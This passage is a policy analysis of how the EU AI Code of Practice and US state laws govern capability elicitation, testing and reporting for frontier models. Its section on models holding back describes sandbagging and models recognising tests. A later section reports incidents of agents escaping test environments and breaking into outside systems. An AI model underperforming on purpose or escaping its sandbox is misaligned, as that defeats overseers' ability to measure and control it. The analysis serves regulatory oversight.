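AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost at most $60 each. If a euro is worth at least a dollar, a tenth of the gang's budget would pay for more than 1,600 runs at that price. One attempt with 2.5 million tokens clearly falls short of that. The gang could also build its own scaffolding, look for ways around the refusals, and see immediately whether an attack had worked. To match the gang, the testers would need a helpful-only model or an equally good way past the refusals, a harness designed for hacking,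 a much higher token limit and many attempts. They would also have to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Whether they would also need to fine-tune the model depends on how the developer releases it. The gang could fine-tune the model if the developer offered fine-tuning to customers or let anyone download the model.

The test must also match the model's expected use. If the coding product will give the model a command line, a web browser and a way to shorten long conversations without losing track of the work, the test needs equivalents of all three. Security companies may also have built rival models into products that attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. If the developer knows about these products and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model, the test must match them as well. Those products might be better than anything the gang could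 build, and matching them would then take more elicitation than matching the gang.

The result could change. AISI's hypothetical model from the previous section would score below a 20% danger threshold in the developer's first test, but above it in a test with the gang's resources.

Developers can weaken this requirement because they write their own risk scenarios and so choose the attackers. If the developer replaced the gang with a teenager using a free account, the minimum would fall sharply. The Code partly limits this, because its description of cyber risk covers both newcomers who could attack for the first time and capable attackers who could do more damage. A developer that considered only the teenager would leave out the capable attackers. The state-of-the-art standard also applies whichever attacker the developer chooses.

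### Time, staff, compute and outside testers

Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give their testing teams enough time to design or adapt tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The compute budget must allow for sufficiently long runs, several runs at once and repeats. Staffing and engineering support must also be adequate, and the engineers' work includes finding software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. METR would count most of these bugs and refusals as spurious failures.

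The teams also need access to the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. This includes a helpful-only model "if it exists", which suggests that a developer need not make one for testing. Where appropriate, testers should be able to see the model's reasoning and some of its internal activity. They should have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The Code lists a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work as possible signs of such expertise.

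The 20 days are the most concrete part of the appendix, but they measure time rather than success. A team could spend four weeks improving a harness that had a basic flaw. A regulator could still learn something from a much shorter period, since a developer that finished testing for biological weapons in three days would need a good explanation.

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, and the same elicitation standard applies to their work. They must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, and it may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission.

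A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similarly-safe exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. A later tester could get a much higher score from the same model, revealing under-elicitation that both the developer and the first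 outside team missed, but customers would already have the model by then.

### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and improvements in the model's abilities after the test.

Suppose the danger threshold is 20% and a model scores 14%. If the developer thinks better elicitation might add 4 points, the model remains below the threshold at 18%. But if outside users got the developer's previous model to score 10 points higher than the developer had before release, a margin based on that experience would put the new model at 24%, above the threshold.

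The Code does not set the size of the margin, and a fixed number of points could be misleading. A margin works best for errors that the developer already suspects. In AISI's tests, raising the token limit alone increased the hacking time horizon of the most capable models sevenfold. A developer that had tested only with the lower limit would have had little reason to choose a margin that large.

### Where less applies

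During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests do not have to follow Appendix 3, so signatories have no duty to elicit well when running them. That seems reasonable, because four weeks of testing after every stage of training would be impractical. But developers use the results to decide whether they need a deeper assessment, and a weak test may not prompt one. The full process becomes compulsory before the model goes on the market, so until then a developer could use a capable model internally based on light tests.

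Under the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, the developer compares the new model with a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the ability in question. The developer can disregard small improvements that do not materially increase the risk.

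This exception removes the need for outside evaluators, both before and after release. Developers must still run the benchmarks under the Code's rules for evaluations, so the elicitation standard still applies. But a comparison of two scores depends on how well the testers elicited each model. If they ran both in a harness that suited only the older one, the newer model could look equally capable when it was stronger. The reference model may also have had no full assessment under the Code, since any model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Few people would worry about a new model that was truly no more capable than those, so the practical danger is mostly that a flawed comparison will hide a more capable one.

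### How the text took this form

The drafters published a third draft of the Code on 11 March 2025, four months before the final version (Agence Europe, *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) already committed signatories to "state-of-the-art model evaluations". It would also have required developers to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release. The final text requires outsiders only to evaluate the model, so the developer judges what the results mean for the overall risk.

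The third draft also dropped the key performance indicators (KPIs) that earlier drafts had attached to each measure. The drafters wanted measures specific enough for developers to know how to meet them, but also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and leave room for rapid change. A phrase like "state of the art" leaves that room, because its content can change without an amendment to the Code, but it is much less useful to developers who need to know how to comply.

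Companies had pressed for fewer fixed requirements. On 10 February 2025, Microsoft sent the German economics ministry an unsigned paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. The paper appears in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, where the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (Lobbyregister, 2024) lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the filer.

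Three of Microsoft's objections bear on elicitation. It opposed a commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours, because it said this would lock in current methods and discourage better ones, such as automated red teaming. It argued that giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, compute and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms. It also wanted developers to evaluate only the model, without having to consider every relevant system someone might build around it.

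The final Code doesn't require a fixed share of engineering hours. Microsoft had a fair point that hours measure effort rather than results, and a good automated tool might find more in less time. The Code still requires "adequate" time, compute and access for outside evaluators, which leaves room for argument about how much is enough. The drafters also kept the requirement that elicitation match the expected use. They acknowledged that the Code applies to models, not AI systems, but included surrounding software and inference compute because of "their importance to the model's effects", a decision supported by the evidence on scaffolding.

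Other industry groups had mixed reactions. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. After the final version, BSA (2025), which represents large software companies including Microsoft, welcomed its closer fit with the Act. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, found the Code simpler than the first drafts but still objected that its testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded. The objection to vague wording is almost the opposite of Microsoft's complaint about excessive detail. Removing numbers gives developers more freedom but makes it harder for them to know when they have done enough.

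Critics on the other side thought industry had too much influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process, in a report covered by Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. What happened to Microsoft's three objections only partly fits that account.

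### Judging the effort against human attackers

A regulator could check some of the Code's requirements without much technical work, such as how long the testers had or whether they used a helpful-only model. It is much harder to judge whether the testers did enough elicitation.

One sign that elicitation was enough is that the score stops rising as testers add more effort, but a plateau shows only that more of the same method would add little. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the last increase in reasoning effort added only 3.4 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. A tester might have concluded that the model was close to its limit, even though changing the harness would have added about 36 more points.

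A second team, which METR suggests, would provide better evidence if it used different methods and still could not beat the score. The Code's definitions of a rigorous evaluation include related checks, such as repeating a test under different conditions, varying the strength of the prompts, reading the records of individual runs closely and having the results independently reproduced. Signatories must describe their elicitation to the AI Office, so officials can at least ask which of these checks a developer ran.

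When the danger comes from human attackers, a test that fails to elicit a dangerous capability can set an upper limit on the risk if three conditions hold. The testers must have at least as much access, skill, time and compute as any realistic attacker, the tasks must represent what attackers would try to do, and attackers must not later gain a much better technique. Under these conditions, the testers only have to discover what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it can do.

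Developers of closed models can remove refusals, inspect the model's reasoning and fine-tune it in ways that customers cannot. If someone publishes a better elicitation technique after release, the developer can restrict access while testing again. Developers have less of an advantage when anyone can download the model, because attackers can modify it for as long as they like and the developer cannot withdraw it.

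Even with a closed model, a small team testing for four weeks may miss something that one of a very large number of users finds over months or years. This may be the best reason for the safety margin. For the same reason, the developer's claim deserves more weight when outside testers have had the model for some time and have not improved on the developer's results.

### When the model may be holding back

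The reasoning about human attackers does not work if the model itself withholds an ability. For example, a model might be able to copy itself to an outside server but deliberately fail when testers ask it to. Even if the testers matched the skill and budget of any criminal gang, their results would be weak evidence of what the model would do later on its own.

If a model withholds its hacking ability from both testers and criminals, the gang in the earlier scenario gains nothing from it, and the remaining danger is that the model uses the ability itself. If the model holds back only when it recognises a test, the gang may also get the full ability, and the developer's test will have understated both dangers. Apollo Research's findings on GPT-5.5 are therefore concerning even though the model scored well, because a model that often recognises tests has at least one of the things it would need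 to sandbag only during tests.

Prompting is a poor remedy for deliberate underperformance because a model can ignore a prompt. Fine-tuning is more promising because it changes the model. Researchers have tested fine-tuning on models they had given hidden abilities, so they knew which abilities it should recover.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on a few high-quality examples of a task was often enough to fully recover an ability they had hidden. Training on one task could also recover abilities hidden in other areas. When they had no examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, still often worked. They warned that fine-tuning might be unreliable without high-quality examples, which may be unavailable if a model's hidden abilities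 exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that take less effort, using models whose abilities were harder to recover. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task. A developer that had tested prompts only on multiple-choice questions could have put too much confidence in prompting.

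A third experiment tested whether sandbagging can be detected and whether training can overcome it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and asked another team to identify which ones did so. The second team could not do this reliably. However, training consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, even with a single correct example of the task. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

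To make a rule-out claim, the developer needs to know whether the model can cross the danger threshold. The developer can learn this from a higher score after fine-tuning, so it matters less whether the model had been hiding its ability or had needed training. This supports reading Appendix 3.2 as requiring fine-tuning wherever sandbagging is a serious possibility, even though the words "such as" introduce fine-tuning as an example.

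The results are encouraging for tasks with known solutions, such as hacking exercises, where experts can write a correct solution and a computer can check whether the model has broken in. The results are less encouraging for biology, where a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a procedure works, and for tasks that no human can yet do. Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to reward, and a model that never makes a real attempt during training won't produce any.

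Similar experiments could also help regulators by providing an estimate of q₁ in Kaur's formula, the chance that a developer's procedure would succeed on a dangerous model. The developer would run its usual elicitation on models whose abilities a separate team had hidden. If it recovered the hidden abilities in 18 of 20 models, its estimate of q₁ would be about 0.9, the figure for the stronger procedure in the earlier illustration. The Code does not require this exercise, and the estimate would apply to a model that had learned to hide an ability by itself only if that model responded to training in the same way as the purpose-built ones.

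## What the EU Code makes developers report about elicitation, and who can read it

An official judging whether a developer's testers did enough will normally start with the developer's own account of the tests. Companies that have signed the Code give this account in a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), which they send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Customers, researchers and journalists may see only a summary of it, or nothing.

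### The contents of the Model Report

Most of the requirements about evaluations are in Measure 7.3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. A signatory must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how it ran the evaluations, what tasks they contained, how it scored them and how it elicited the model. It must compare the scores with human baselines where they exist, between versions of the model and "across the evaluation settings".

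The requirement to describe elicitation refers to Appendix 3.2, where signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation. The description should therefore cover whichever techniques from the appendix the testers used, such as scaffolding, tools, extra inference compute and fine-tuning. A developer that used a poor harness but described it accurately would comply with Measure 7.3 but break its promise in Appendix 3.2.

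The comparison across settings could reveal under-elicitation better than any other part of the report. Suppose the developer in the hospital scenario had tested AISI's hypothetical model with limits of 2 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens. Its report would show scores of about 5%, 17% and 30%, and an official could see that the score kept rising with more tokens. If the developer had used only the lowest limit, it would have no other scores to compare. The Code does not define "evaluation settings", and Measure 7.3 does not require a developer to try more than one.

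The report must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when "fully elicited". For example, a model might solve 3% of hacking tasks in the version customers get, which refuses most of them, and 15% in a helpful-only version with a good harness. An official would learn from this how much the developer relies on refusals, but not whether 15% is the most the model can do, because "fully elicited" refers to the standard in Appendix 3.2 and the developer is the first to judge whether it has met that standard.

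Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain the safety margin, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a developer might write that its rule-out claim for cyberattacks would fail if someone published a harness that doubled the model's score. The AI Office would then know what to watch for after release.

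The AI Office also gets some information about effort, because the developer must describe the access, time, staff, compute and other resources that it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators. Outside evaluators can instead send their part of this description directly to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.4, the developer must also pass on any available reports from those evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why the Code allowed that.

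### Attempts and token limits

Measure 7.3 does not mention the number of attempts per task, the token limit, the cost of a run or the version of the harness. An official who wanted these details would have to read its more general wording as covering them.

The number of attempts probably belongs in the description of scoring. If a developer counted a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded, it could hardly explain the score without mentioning the ten attempts. A developer that made one attempt per task could more easily leave that out. Token limits seem to belong in the description of elicitation, since Appendix 3.2 gives adapting test-time compute as an example of elicitation. But a developer could write that it gave the model "substantial test-time compute" and claim to have described it.

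Readers also can't work out the limit on each run from the testing team's compute budget. A budget of €100,000 could pay for 2,000 runs at €50 each or 20,000 runs at €5 each, and the €5 runs might stop long before the model had finished.

The Code's glossary comes closest to requiring exact settings. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible for the set-up, and they must be reproducible. Developers can help show internal validity by disclosing the "environmental parameters used", which would naturally include a token limit. They can show reproducibility by, for example, giving the AI Office adequate amounts of the test code, data, computing environment and elicitation techniques. Officials with all of these could look up the token limit and rerun the test with a higher one. However, the glossary presents these disclosures only as examples,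 so a developer could try to show reproducibility through peer review instead.

The AI Office could still argue from the Code's purpose that it needs the numbers, because an official cannot assess a low score without knowing whether it came from one attempt or a hundred. However, under one of the Code's recitals, the level of detail in reports should be proportionate to the systemic risk. A developer could then argue that a short account is enough because its model is weak. But its evidence of that weakness would be the same test it had described so briefly.

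It is harder for officials to learn which methods the testers did not try. Measure 7.3 requires a description of how the developer elicited the model, and a developer that never fine-tuned it could describe its scaffolding at length without mentioning fine-tuning. An experienced official would probably notice the omission and ask about it, but a less experienced one might assume from the length of the description that it was complete.

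### Five random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In a hacking test, a sample could be the full record of one attempt. The developer must also include any particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and must supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

These records can fill some of the gaps in a vague description by showing which tools the model called, whether it refused the task and whether it ran out of tokens before finishing. Because the samples must be random, the developer cannot choose only the runs that make its testing look careful.

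Five is a small number, though. If a fault spoiled a fraction f of a large set of runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one spoiled run is

1 − (1 − f)^5

A fault that affected half the runs would appear in the samples 97% of the time. One that affected a tenth of them would appear 41% of the time, and one that affected a hundredth only 5% of the time. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a tenth of the runs.

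Five samples are therefore reasonably good for finding a fault that affects the whole test, such as a token limit that cuts off most attempts, but poor for finding a bug that affects a few tasks. Such a bug may still matter near a danger threshold, where a few tasks can decide the result.

### When the AI Office gets the report

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require it to withhold, so it cannot redact information to protect commercial secrets. The national security exception could matter in tests related to nuclear or biological weapons, where a government may have classified some of the tasks.

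An unredacted report can still lack detail, because the ban on redactions only stops a developer from hiding what it has written. The Code also lets a developer send the report and launch the model on the same day, so the AI Office may discover weak elicitation only once people are using the model.

A signatory can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report with the information specified in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.5 covers changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes models more capable.

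The interim report need not contain anything from Measure 7.3. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office could therefore have the developer's conclusion and its safety margin but not the test results, the account of elicitation or the samples. The developer might include some of this in the "detailed justification" under Measure 7.2, since a rule-out claim is hard to defend in detail without discussing the tests, but it would decide how much to include.

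The delay matters most for a model that anyone can download, because three weeks is long enough for copies to spread beyond recall.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may reduce the level of detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary" to reflect their size and capacity. This could reasonably excuse a small firm from writing a long analysis of every test, but it would be a weak reason to omit the token limit or the number of attempts, which take one line to state. Few small companies train frontier models, so the allowance probably affects a minority of reports.

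### When a developer must update it

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update a Model Report, even if nobody has changed the model, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. Two of the Code's examples are closely connected to elicitation.

One change that requires a developer to update its report is a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, additional tools or more inference compute. Suppose a developer tested its coding agent with 10 million tokens per task and later wants to sell a version that can use 100 million. If this would materially change what the agent can do, the developer must assess the risks again and update the report before it offers the new version.

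The other example is a material improvement in evaluation methods. AISI's findings on token limits could trigger an update, because a developer that relied on a low limit would have reason to doubt its own rule-out claim. The Code sets no fixed deadline for updates prompted by this kind of discovery, but the developer should finish within a reasonable time. Once the developer approves the update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

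Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities and the resources available to it have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A developer using the first exception must still respond to better elicitation methods, but that duty then depends more heavily on the developer noticing that outsiders have learned to elicit more from an unchanged model.

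Each update must include a log of what changed and why. An official could use these logs to check whether earlier scores were too low, and by how much, before judging the safety margin for the developer's next model.

### The records behind the report

The AI Office can ask for more than the Model Report contains. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must maintain a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results and strategies, and provide it on request. They must keep it for at least ten years after putting the model on the market.

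Developers must also keep track of their key decisions in assessing risks, and of their reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or the state of the art. An official could use this requirement to ask why a developer considered 2.5 million tokens enough, or why it did not fine-tune the model. The developer does not have to store the answers in one place and may compile them after receiving the request. That saves paperwork, but makes it easier to come up with a reason later for a choice that nobody thought about at the time.

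Part of this duty comes from the AI Act itself. Measure 10.1 covers the documentation duties in Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI, according to *Code of Practice* (2025) by Oliver, Bommasani and colleagues, who led the drafting of the Code's transparency chapter. Section 2 requires developers to describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, including their criteria, metrics and how they identify the model's limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, including fine-tuning.

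Annex XI also applies to developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, and they must provide the documentation on request. But the annex doesn't mention elicitation, scaffolding, attempts or inference compute. Its reference to fine-tuning could mean the training that shaped the released product, rather than training by testers to find the model's limits. To require these details from a developer that hasn't signed, the AI Office would have to argue that a detailed description of an evaluation strategy must include them. That argument is reasonable, but signatories have explicitly promised to describe how they elicited the model.

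### The public summary

Measure 10.2 contains the Code's only general duty to publish anything from a Model Report. Signatories must publish a summarised version "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and material that would make their safeguards less effective. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

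A summary can include the two things Measure 10.2 requires, a high-level result and a high-level description of the safeguards, without giving any of the five elicitation settings. This invented summary does so: "We assessed whether the model could help carry out serious cyberattacks. It remained below our danger threshold. We monitor its use and block harmful requests."

The AI Office could still object, because the word "include" introduces a minimum in the Code and the two descriptions need not be the whole summary. The text must also summarise the Model Report, and a fair summary of a document about testing would normally cover how the testing was done. The words "insofar as necessary" support a more practical objection, which is that independent evaluators who test the model after release could assess its risks much better if they knew which set-up they were trying to outperform.

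Even so, the invented summary would probably comply. Measure 10.2 does not mention elicitation or any other testing method, and it calls only for "high-level" descriptions. An official who called the summary a breach would have to rely on the Code's general purpose against fairly clear wording. The developer could also argue that publication was unnecessary because the AI Office already had the full report.

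The permitted removals matter less than this weak starting point, because a developer does not have to justify leaving out something it was never required to include.

The public cannot rely on the AI Office to release what developers do not publish. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, especially trade secrets and confidential business information. The Code applies this protection to everything signatories submit. Developers may still publish more themselves, and Measure 7.7 allows them to deliver the Model Report through a public link.

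The table applies the Code's wording to each of the five settings.

| Setting | Must the developer use it? | Must it tell the AI Office? | Must it publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Yes, at least to match expected use and relevant attackers | Yes, in describing elicitation, but the Code does not say in how much detail | No |
| Tools | Yes, on the same basis | Yes, with the same uncertainty about detail | No |
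| Sampling budget | Not named, but matching attackers may require many attempts | Not named, but probably part of how the developer ran and scored the test | No |
| Inference compute | Named as an example, and may be necessary to match attackers or expected use | Yes, in describing elicitation, but no explicit duty to state a token limit | No |
| Fine-tuning | Named as an example, and probably necessary where attackers could do it or sandbagging is a serious concern | Yes if the testers used it, but no explicit duty to say that they did not | No |

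The last column covers only explicit duties. A developer might have to publish a setting if omitting it would make the summary misleading, but Measure 10.2 doesn't state this requirement.

### Powers to demand a better account

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. The Commission's powers include requesting information and getting access to models for evaluation, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the American law firm WSGR.

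The first step against a vague Model Report would probably be a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The request can cover any information the AI Office needs to check compliance with Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it must identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Developers that ignore a request, or give an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (€600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion).

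A precise request from the AI Office could make up for much of the Code's vagueness. A developer can argue about whether "how the model was elicited" includes the number of attempts, but it would have much less room to argue if the Office asked, "How many attempts did the model get at each task, and what was the token limit?" But officials need to know what to ask, and they have to ask it again for each model.

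If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. That could settle a dispute about elicitation more convincingly than further correspondence. For example, if a developer reported that its model solved 5% of a set of hacking tasks, and officials got it to solve 30% of the same tasks with a better harness, they would no longer need to argue about whether the developer's description was adequate. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

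### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

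Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in general terms in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report. She said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. The Commission also sent them guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model, because testing these systems requires expertise and enough time.

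The questions covered security, outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen has not said publicly that any of them concerned scaffolding, attempts or token limits. The answers about outside evaluators might include some of this information, since the Code's elicitation standard also applies to those evaluators. If the Commission's guidance specifies which settings they should record, it could lead to more disclosure than the questions do.

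Attention has since moved to incidents during testing. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In another, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

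The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials were still analysing the companies' answers to the first requests. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions also ask how the companies have changed their risk assessments. An honest answer might include changes to elicitation, but a company could also discuss only security.

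These cases have exposed a disagreement about what the Act covers. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. That argument would be strongest for a model that the developer never releases. It seems weaker as a reason to withhold test results for a model that the developer later sells, because Article 55 and Annex XI expressly require developers to evaluate such models and document the results.

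As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation of its own under these powers. This is not surprising, since enforcement began only four months ago and Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first. But it leaves officials relying on what the companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

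Staffing may be the main obstacle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began. That is fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that received questions about safety. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

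The computing costs of checking a suspicious result could be modest. At the maximum of $60 a run in AISI's hacking tests, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $24,000. But the AI Office would still need people who could build a good harness and recognise a spurious failure, and developers are trying to hire the same people.

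## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

Under the EU Code, officials receive a description of how testers elicited a model's capabilities, but the public may get only a brief summary. California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and state officials receive little else about the tests a developer runs before release.

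AISI's hypothetical model from the earlier sections is a simple way to compare the three laws. The model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a large developer with a danger threshold of 20% tests it only at the lower limit, as an agent working alone, and publishes two sentences about cyberattacks: "The model solved 5% of our hacking tasks. It is below our danger threshold." A reader could not tell from this that the model would exceed the threshold with a higher token limit.

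### California's transparency report

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 basic operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

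Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers below the revenue threshold do not have to publish any test results.

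Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

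That definition seems to leave out cases where a criminal gang closely directs a model as it breaks into a hospital's network. A developer might therefore not have to report on that danger, however well or badly it tested the model for it.

For an attack that the model carries out alone, the developer's two sentences would probably be enough as a summary of the results. The developer would also have to summarise the assessment itself, but the act does not define a summary, so a line such as "We gave the model 40 hacking tasks on a practice network" might be enough.

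California's act specifically lists what the report must contain. It says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures, which implies that a report can fall short of best practice and still comply. California could still argue that the act requires more than the list, because it tells courts to interpret it liberally and the legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

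No clause in these laws requires a developer to report the scaffolding, tools, number of attempts or inference compute used in an evaluation. Fine-tuning is relevant only to whether a model's training exceeded the compute threshold. The word "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deceptive behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

State officials receive little more information than developers publish. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The act does not let OES demand test records or add to what transparency reports must contain. OES can make regulations only about which federal incident-reporting rules developers may follow instead of the state's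 own.

### Promises in a developer's own framework

The "frontier AI framework" that each large developer must publish could still cover elicitation. It must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including setting danger thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them, applying safeguards, reviewing the assessments before release, and using outside evaluators. The other topics include the security of unreleased models and internal governance.

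Elicitation fits most naturally under the assessment of thresholds. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer that wrote "we run a range of suitable evaluations" would have described an approach.

The framework's precision matters because the developer must follow what it publishes. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to giving the model ten attempts at every hacking task and doubling the token limit until the score rises by less than a point, while another developer commits to "appropriate elicitation". The test behind the 5% score would clearly break the first commitment, because each doubling raises the hypothetical model's score by about 5 points. The second developer's lawyers could defend almost any test as appropriate.

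The first developer would also have to disclose more, because its transparency report must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, including what it did about attempts and token limits. The second developer would have little to summarise. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since the most precise commitments carry the most legal risk.

A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would then learn that the developer had dropped its promise of ten attempts, though possibly only after it had released a model.

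### When a low score becomes a misleading statement

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

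If the developer in the example had tested its model at both token limits and published only the lower score, California would have a strong case. The developer's own results would contradict its claim that the model was below the threshold.

The case is harder if the developer never ran the longer test. The 5% figure is accurate, and the testers may sincerely believe that the model is safe, but the exception also requires the statement to be reasonable. The state could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a limit of 2 million tokens after AISI published evidence that success keeps rising far beyond it. The developer could answer that the field has no agreed limit. A court would probably need expert witnesses to decide.

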